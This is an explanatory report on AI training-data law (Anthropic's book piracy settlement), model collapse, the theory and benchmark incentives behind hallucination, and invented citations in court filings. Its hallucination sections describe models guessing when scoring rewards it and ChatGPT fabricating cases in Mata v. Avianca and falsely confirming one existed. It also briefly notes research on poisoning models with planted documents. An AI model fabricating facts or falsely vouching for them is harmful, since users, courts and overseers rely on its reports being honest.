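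Anthropic at first got its books for free by downloading pirated copies. Early in 2021 Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. In June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site, and a year later the company downloaded at least two million from a similar site, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". For legal reasons, staff later became less keen on training with pirated books, but the company kept them.

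In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had led partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. The company then spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

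The fault lay in how Anthropic's managers chose to acquire and keep the books. A pirated copy of a book contains the same words as a scanned one, so a model learns much the same from either. Better training therefore could not have prevented the problem, and testing the finished model would not have revealed it.

### What the June 2025 ruling separated

US law permits some copying without the owner's consent as fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Anthropic argued that it had made all its copies for a single purpose, which was training. Alsup instead considered three uses separately:

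| Factor | Copies for training | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
| Nature of the work | Favours the authors | Favours the authors | Favours the authors |
| Amount copied | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
| Effect on the market | Favours Anthropic | Neutral | Favours the authors |
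| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup considered training highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from the original. He reasoned that readers have always learned from books and then written their own, and that nobody pays each time they remember a passage. The authors argued that models would flood the market with competing books. He compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and held that copyright does not protect authors from that sort of competition. He also held that they were not entitled to a market in training licences, even if one could develop.

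The judge allowed the scanning on the narrower ground that Anthropic had bought each printed copy and destroyed it, so the digital file replaced the book without adding a copy.

Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had kept the files permanently for any use that might arise, even files of books it had decided never to train on, and each download replaced a sale. Buying a book later would not remove liability for the earlier theft, although it might reduce the damages. Alsup also doubted that any developer could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book it could have bought, even if it used the file only for training and then deleted it immediately. He did not need to decide this, because Anthropic had kept its files.

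Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the books they were trained on, some almost word for word. This mattered less than it might have because Anthropic had placed filtering software between the models and the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user infringing text. He wrote that the case would be different if it had.

### The settlement

The ruling left the claims over the pirated library to a jury. Damages could have ranged from $200 to $150,000 per book, depending mainly on whether the company had infringed innocently or wilfully. For the 482,460 books the settlement eventually covered, the total would have been between about $96 million and $72 billion. The authors could also have lost and received nothing. The two sides agreed on settlement terms in August 2025.

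Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before costs and fees. In its *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), the court noted that this was four times the usual minimum of $750 and called the settlement the largest in a copyright class action. Anthropic must also destroy its copies of the books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, unless the law requires it to preserve them. In return, the authors and publishers gave up their claims over past copying and training, so the company could keep using its existing models. They kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, so the settlement does not license future training.

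Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, many of them duplicates, but the settlement covers fewer than half a million books. A book qualified only if it had a standard identification number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. Some writers whose books were unregistered objected. The court overruled them in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) because the settlement did not affect their rights. They get no money from it and would have to sue separately.

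The court gave its final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, owners had claimed at least 91.3% of the listed books and withdrawn only 1,802 from the settlement. Two groups of lawyers appealed, but only over fees, and the appeals did not delay the settlement. The authors' lawyers expected a first payment of $2,203.56 for each of 449,731 claimed books by mid-November, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026). Authors often share this payment with their publishers. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website later gave the week of 23 November for the first payments, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported that authors had begun to receive them that week.

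Anthropic still owed $450 million plus interest at that point, due by September 2027 or 30 days after a qualifying funding event, whichever came first. The company's IPO in November qualified, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), so the last payment should fall due in December.

### What the case means for other developers

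The settlement gives other developers an idea of the price of piracy. Anthropic is paying about $3,000 for each listed book, far more than it would have cost to buy and scan a second-hand copy. One judge has also approved buying and scanning books, which doesn't require the publisher's consent and earns the author nothing when the copy is second-hand.

The case is also a warning about data governance. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into its training mixtures but later took it back, and Alsup held against the company the gaps this left in the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training data, but much of what is known about Anthropic's library came out only because the authors sued.

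Neither the ruling nor the settlement binds other judges. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a similar case about its Llama models, because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He expected training without permission to be unlawful in many other cases. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, since one person with a model can produce countless competing works. The judges disagreed about whether copyright protects authors from competition by books that copy none of their sentences. Bartz settled before an appeals court could consider this question.

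The first US appeals ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit decided Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained a rival search engine on headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw. The court rejected Ross's fair use defence, but the product did not generate text, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes. Alsup had declined to follow the lower court's decision for the same reason. The appeals judges regarded the case as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, so the ruling may have limited force against LLM developers.

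The court held that copyright protects the headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that this misapplies the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a form of words when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. If it is right, the question of fair use would not arise, because there would have been nothing protected to copy.

### Model-written text and withdrawn consent

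C4's machine-translated patents were an early example of the growing problem of machine-generated text in training data. The web pages developers collect now also include text written by earlier models, and several experiments have tested how training on it affects later models.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Quality fell with each generation. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

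Rare material disappears first because a generated sample can miss it entirely. If an expression occurs in one sentence in 1,000, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor, the chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The successor would then have no examples to learn from, and later generations would be unlikely to recover the expression. Dialects as scarce as African American English in C4 would be particularly vulnerable.

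The result depends on replacing the old text in each round. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data, the decline was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added the new text to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they could calculate the error exactly. If the first model has an error of c, replacing the data gives an error of nc after n rounds. Accumulating it gives c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds about 1.64c. After ten rounds, the error is 10c with replacement and about 1.55c with accumulation. Their experiments with small language models and models for images and molecules showed the same pattern.

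Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since they can keep old collections when they add new pages. Collapse like that in the first experiment is therefore unlikely as long as they keep enough human writing. But adding genuine text does not reduce every problem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small, roughly fixed number of planted documents can affect models of different sizes.

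New human writing is also becoming harder to obtain with consent. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined 14,000 web domains that feed C4 and two other corpora, and tracked changes to the instructions for crawlers in the sites' robots.txt files. Within about a year, sites that supplied roughly 5% of C4's tokens had fully blocked AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was over 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

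These restrictions depend on cooperation, because robots.txt is a request that a crawler can ignore. Developers who obey it lose some of the best-maintained sources, which others can still get free by ignoring it, much as Anthropic once did with books. The file also has no effect on existing copies. C4 contains pages collected in April 2019, and a site that blocks crawlers today cannot remove its text from the corpus or from the models trained on it.

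## Benchmark scoring: why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Accurate and lawfully obtained training text would not stop a model from inventing facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain assumptions a pretrained model will make false statements even if all its training text was true. They also argue that many of these errors survive later training because the best-known tests reward guessing. They published a first version in September 2025 as the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

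One example is the question "What does PGGB stand for?" The answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Instead of replying "I don't know", ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

### From judging statements to producing them

The proof connects writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A language model can do both, because it assigns a probability to every possible text, and a high probability can be treated as a judgment that the text is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that is bad at judging statements must also produce false ones.

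Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for the number in each. The training text is a sample from a larger body of text that contains only valid statements. To test the model as a judge, take half the test statements from that larger body and pick the other half at random from E. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is then:

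err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test statements it misclassifies ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is.

The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half test. An error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. For valid statements that the model wrongly rejects, the argument relies on calibration. Suppose they make up 10% of the test, and therefore 20% of the larger body of text. A calibrated model also puts about 20% of its own probability on statements it rejects. There are only |V| valid statements, and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can account for very little of this 20%, and the rest must go to errors.

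For example, suppose writers mention 1,000 people equally often, and only to state their birthdays. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days for each of the other 200 people. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. Each date for an unknown person has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the model rejects all of these dates, including the 200 correct ones. Those 200 are a fifth of the valid statements, which make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 364/365 of 20%, or about 19.9%.

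### Calibration and facts that appear once

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, measured by δ. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the larger body of text.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too little probability in total, raising all their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the rest would lower the loss. Minimising the loss therefore removes the difference, provided the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If it gives every date a probability of 1 in 365 for an unknown person's birthday, it is perfectly calibrated, but when it has to produce a date, it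 will almost always be wrong.

How often a model faces such a question depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that Alan Turing devised. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one seen of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once, called the singleton rate, estimates the chance that the next fact is new to the model. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

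The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million examples, this minimum falls below 8%, because the third term alone subtracts almost 12 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the bound much in this setting.

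The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the result by treating the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, since the training text contains no information about them. No training method could therefore predict them better than chance.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because the theorem already allows for them. A calibrated model learns how often people reply "I don't know" to a question, which may have little to do with whether the model can answer correctly.

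### Which models the bound covers

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text is free of errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask the kinds of question the training text answers. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and they expect this to raise error rates. They also assume that answers are random and unrelated, which is reasonable for birthdays but less so for nationality, which a model can often guess from a name.

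The singleton rate doesn't explain every hallucination. It is close to zero for capital cities, which models rarely get wrong. It should also be low for books and articles, since their authors mention them on web pages, in CVs and in other publications. Yet models are known for inventing references, including some that lawyers have submitted to courts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Some errors come from a poor model and disappear with a better one. In the researchers' tests, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and counted one.

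Another difficulty is what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the theory, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024. In that version, a fact is any statement that the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. With the newer theorem, the user can choose what to count as an error, but the training text must contain no such errors, which would exclude a corpus full of common misconceptions.

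The most important limit is that the bound depends on calibration, so it covers models straight after pretraining. Post-training rewards other things and can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A poorly calibrated model can escape the bound by saying "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that would never hallucinate because it has a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. A company therefore cannot use the theorem to excuse errors in a finished product.

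### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so the best strategy for a model that does not know the answer is always to guess. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it names a date, and no chance if it says "I don't know".

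Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an invented answer could score higher than an honest "I don't know".

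*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes the same pattern in four other popular benchmarks and distinguishes between multiple-choice and open questions. A random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options earns a quarter of a point on average, whereas guessing on an open question raises the expected score only if the model has some information about the answer. Some specialised tests, such as the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, reward abstention, but they have less influence on the main leaderboards.

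Benchmark scoring can affect a model's behaviour because developers use scores to choose training data, methods and the version of a model to release. Accuracy can hide how often a model answers wrongly, as two of OpenAI's smaller models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

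OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says a model should ideally give many correct answers and few incorrect ones, and it puts questions the model does not attempt in a separate category. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy often became the headline figure despite this design, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

### Stating the penalty

An obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points if it answers. This is more than zero only when p is greater than a threshold t:

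t = L/(1 + L)

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold t is 0, so the model should always answer. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, 3 points to 75%, and 9 points to 90%. If a model is 60% likely to be right, its expected score for answering under a 1-point penalty is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under a 3-point penalty, its expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

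Some school and university entrance exams have used penalties like these, and researchers had already applied them to language models. Kalai and colleagues go further by proposing that the question itself state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation. A mistake about an abbreviation is usually harmless, but one about the weight limit of a lift could kill someone. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that would act sensibly in both situations may score badly because it assumed the wrong penalty.

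They also propose changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised ones, so that developers no longer have to give up headline accuracy to reduce hallucinations. GPT-5-mini's results support this, because its lower score in the ordinary test came from declining more questions. When the prompt stated that wrong answers carried no penalty, the model declined only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

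In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the reply is "I don't know". The team ran this on four leading models of the time, with and without the scoring rules in the prompt. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average score per question without the consistency check, and the second is the average with it.

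| Model | No penalty, rules not stated (ordinary accuracy) | Penalty of 1, rules not stated | No penalty, rules stated | Penalty of 1, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

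The check reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would leave it out. When the rules were stated, the check raised every model's score.

The table also shows that the penalty helps even when the prompt does not mention it, since the check improved all four scores in that column too. Stating the penalty also leads models to adjust their behaviour, and GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The small gains in the column with stated rules and no penalty are harder to compare with the others because the prompt there told models never to abstain, so the team replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers.

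Stating the rules did not make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections to the incentive explanation

The experiment compared ways of scoring finished models. It did not train one model on accuracy and another with penalties, so it does not measure how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point. Kalai and colleagues name two causes, lack of knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. An experiment could do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model lacks the knowledge in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

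There is better evidence that rewards during training affect guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the idea that scoring affects how often models guess, and suggests that developers can reduce guessing without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

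Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with stated scoring rules are less realistic, because people who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how confident it should be before answering. A model could learn to follow a stated penalty in tests and still guess when a parent asks about a medicine. With suitable scores, a test without stated rules could measure whether a model recognises which mistakes would be serious. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out useful intermediate ones, such as "probably in the autumn, but I'm not certain".

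OpenAI has a stake in this explanation. Three of the four researchers declare that they work or have worked for the company, while Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech declares no competing interests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its public summary of the preprint, describes accuracy-only scoreboards as "motivating developers to build models that guess". This shifts some responsibility to benchmark designers, although OpenAI decides what to reward in training and which results to advertise. It also released GPT-5-mini even though the model had lower SimpleQA accuracy than the older one, so developers can resist pressure from leaderboards. None of this affects the theorems, which anyone can check. But the evidence that benchmarks are a main reason hallucinations persist is weaker than the evidence that accuracy scoring favours guessing.

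### Hallucination rates in late 2026

At least one widely used leaderboard now counts wrong answers against a model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The benchmark adds 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention. Final scores range from −100 to 100. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best scored slightly above zero. In an early 2026 update, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first with 33.

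The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the old version. Models must answer without tools such as web search. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Because the test is now harder, the improvement over the previous year is probably larger than the difference in scores.

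The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67%, so it answered about 12% wrongly. Of the 21% it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to roughly 57% (12/21) instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be several points higher or lower.

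Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. It leaves out correct answers and measures only what a model does when it does not answer correctly, so 57% is not the proportion of the model's answers that are false. Of the questions Claude Fable 5.2 answered either correctly or wrongly, it got about 12 out of 91 wrong, or 13%.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. When it doesn't give the correct answer, it almost always abstains or gives a partial answer. But a low rate alone does not make a model useful. A model that answered 10% of the questions correctly and 1% wrongly, and declined the rest, would have a rate of about 1%. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards if the "1.7B" in its name means 1.7 billion weights. OpenAI had argued that a small model can find it easier to recognise its limits. For example,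 a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to work out how confident to be.

Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake is. With a penalty of L points per mistake, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 12L if its answers stayed the same. A penalty of 3 would give it 43, but a penalty of 9 would give it −29, which is worse than declining every question. Someone preparing for a pub quiz might accept the extra mistakes in return for more correct answers, but a pharmacist probably should not.

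Abstention now also affects the company's main ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the overall index and avoiding hallucinations 5%. In a separate test of legal work, a single material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. Both scoring methods are closer to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, though the index still gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations.

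### What web search changes

Most chatbots can now search the web, which should help with facts that are missing from their training. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and a second language model wrote the follow-up questions. The prompts asked for a source for every factual claim. For every subject except programming, an automated judge looked up each source and checked whether it existed and whether it supported the claim.

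Web search roughly halved the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, the average fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. Search did not help in two areas. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Search prevented invented sources much better than it prevented false claims about real ones. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but it cut the share unsupported by the cited source only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that the models could not open PDF files, the main format for many papers. Legal research tools and Google's AI search summaries also retrieve documents before answering, but still make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing whenever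 a search finds no clear answer.

These rates are high partly because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions on specialised subjects. Outside programming, the figures are shares of individual claims, not of whole replies. In a check against two human annotators, their judge agreed with the humans on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, so some of the errors may be the judge's own. Developers have since replaced both models. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often today's chatbots are wrong in everyday use, but the comparison between results with and without search is still informative.

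The same team also asked models about papers with few citations and artworks by little-known artists, then asked the same questions about papers and artworks that did not exist. The models abstained more often when the item was fictitious and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that a real item leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile. This fits the incentive explanation, although they did not test what caused the difference.

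### Errors on easy questions

Missing knowledge cannot explain a model's mistakes on questions it usually gets right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated tries and closely related versions of a task.

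Much of this drop is arithmetic. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly, with independent mistakes, will get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. But an office that uses a model to read thousands of forms needs it to read every one correctly, so the stricter score may better reflect the office's experience.

The Google researchers who designed the exam kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a human. The results therefore overstate how often models fail on easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

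Stating a penalty would probably not reduce these errors much if the model has no sign that its answer is wrong. Asking the same question twice, as Kalai and colleagues did, could catch some of them, because the answers vary between tries. This at least doubles the computation needed for each reply, and it misses any mistake that the model repeats.

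## Invented citations in court filings

Courts have left an unusually detailed public record of hallucinations. Legal arguments cite earlier decisions, which the other side and the judge can look up. If a citation is false, the judge may describe the error in a written ruling.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz had practised in state courts for about 30 years, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was a "super search engine".

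In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel reviewed the prompts Schwartz had given ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the limitations period, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases". He worded each request as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT made them up, as models that have learned to guess tend to do.

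Six of the decisions were invented. One, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, listed real federal judges and had a plausible docket number that belonged to another case. It began as a claim over one man's death and became a claim by another man who could not board an overbooked flight. Another invented decision, Petersen v. Iran Air, cited itself as a precedent.

Schwartz had no licence to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had already searched for Varghese without success, but he and LoDuca submitted the excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

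Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. A search of either would have shown that the case was not there. Schwartz's question already contained the invented name and citation, which made ChatGPT more likely to say yes.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. The lawyers' conduct after Avianca's warning, including misleading statements to the court, counted most against them, and he wrote that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the error in March.

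The court imposed the fine under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe their case is supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The signer has this duty whatever tool wrote the text, and it continues for as long as they rely on the filing. Whether the company whose model generated a false statement can also be liable is a separate question.

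### Counting the cases

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had hoped that publicity about Mata would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, started a database of similar court decisions. It contained 116 by late May. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, and at 2,334 by 23 November.

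Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It gives no error rate, because that would also require knowing how many filings people had prepared with AI and how many of those contained errors that nobody noticed. If twice as many lawyers used AI and each made half as many mistakes, the count would stay about the same. The United States' large share of the cases partly reflects better public access to its court records.

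The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first part of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. But the recent figures will probably rise, because he keeps finding older decisions. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of those additions must date from before the fourth quarter.

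Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, broke down the American entries from October. People representing themselves accounted for 885, lawyers for 587, and others, such as expert witnesses, for about 20. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In most of them, the court did not identify the tool. Where it did, ChatGPT was the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 entries named products sold specifically to lawyers.

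Britain has a similar pattern. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or law firms. The other 18% are mixed or unclear. He warns that these figures do not show which group makes more mistakes.

Prosecutors and judges appear less often. According to *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court in England, apparently after seeing an AI answer in a web search. Charlotin also lists a Colombian judge whose order contained two false quotations. The country's Supreme Court quashed the order.

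An invented case is the easiest kind of error to detect. Other errors involve real cases, as Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains:

| Error | What it looks like | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The citation leads to nothing, or to another case | Look up the citation |
| False quotation | The case is real but does not contain the quoted words | Search the text of the decision |
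| Misdescribed case | The case is real but does not support the point | Read the decision carefully |
| Outdated law | The case is real but a later court overruled it | Use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |

*A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) analyzed the database up to mid-December 2025 and found that invented cases were the most common type of hallucination. But Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit was often seeing false quotations and false statements of law instead. These are harder to find than invented cases, so a count of known incidents probably understates them more.

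### Two cases from 2026

In Georgia, invented citations got into a court's own order. Hannah Payne, sentenced to life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI software in drafting both a brief opposing the request and a proposed order denying it. The trial court largely adopted the proposed order in September 2025. Nine citations in the final order either did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

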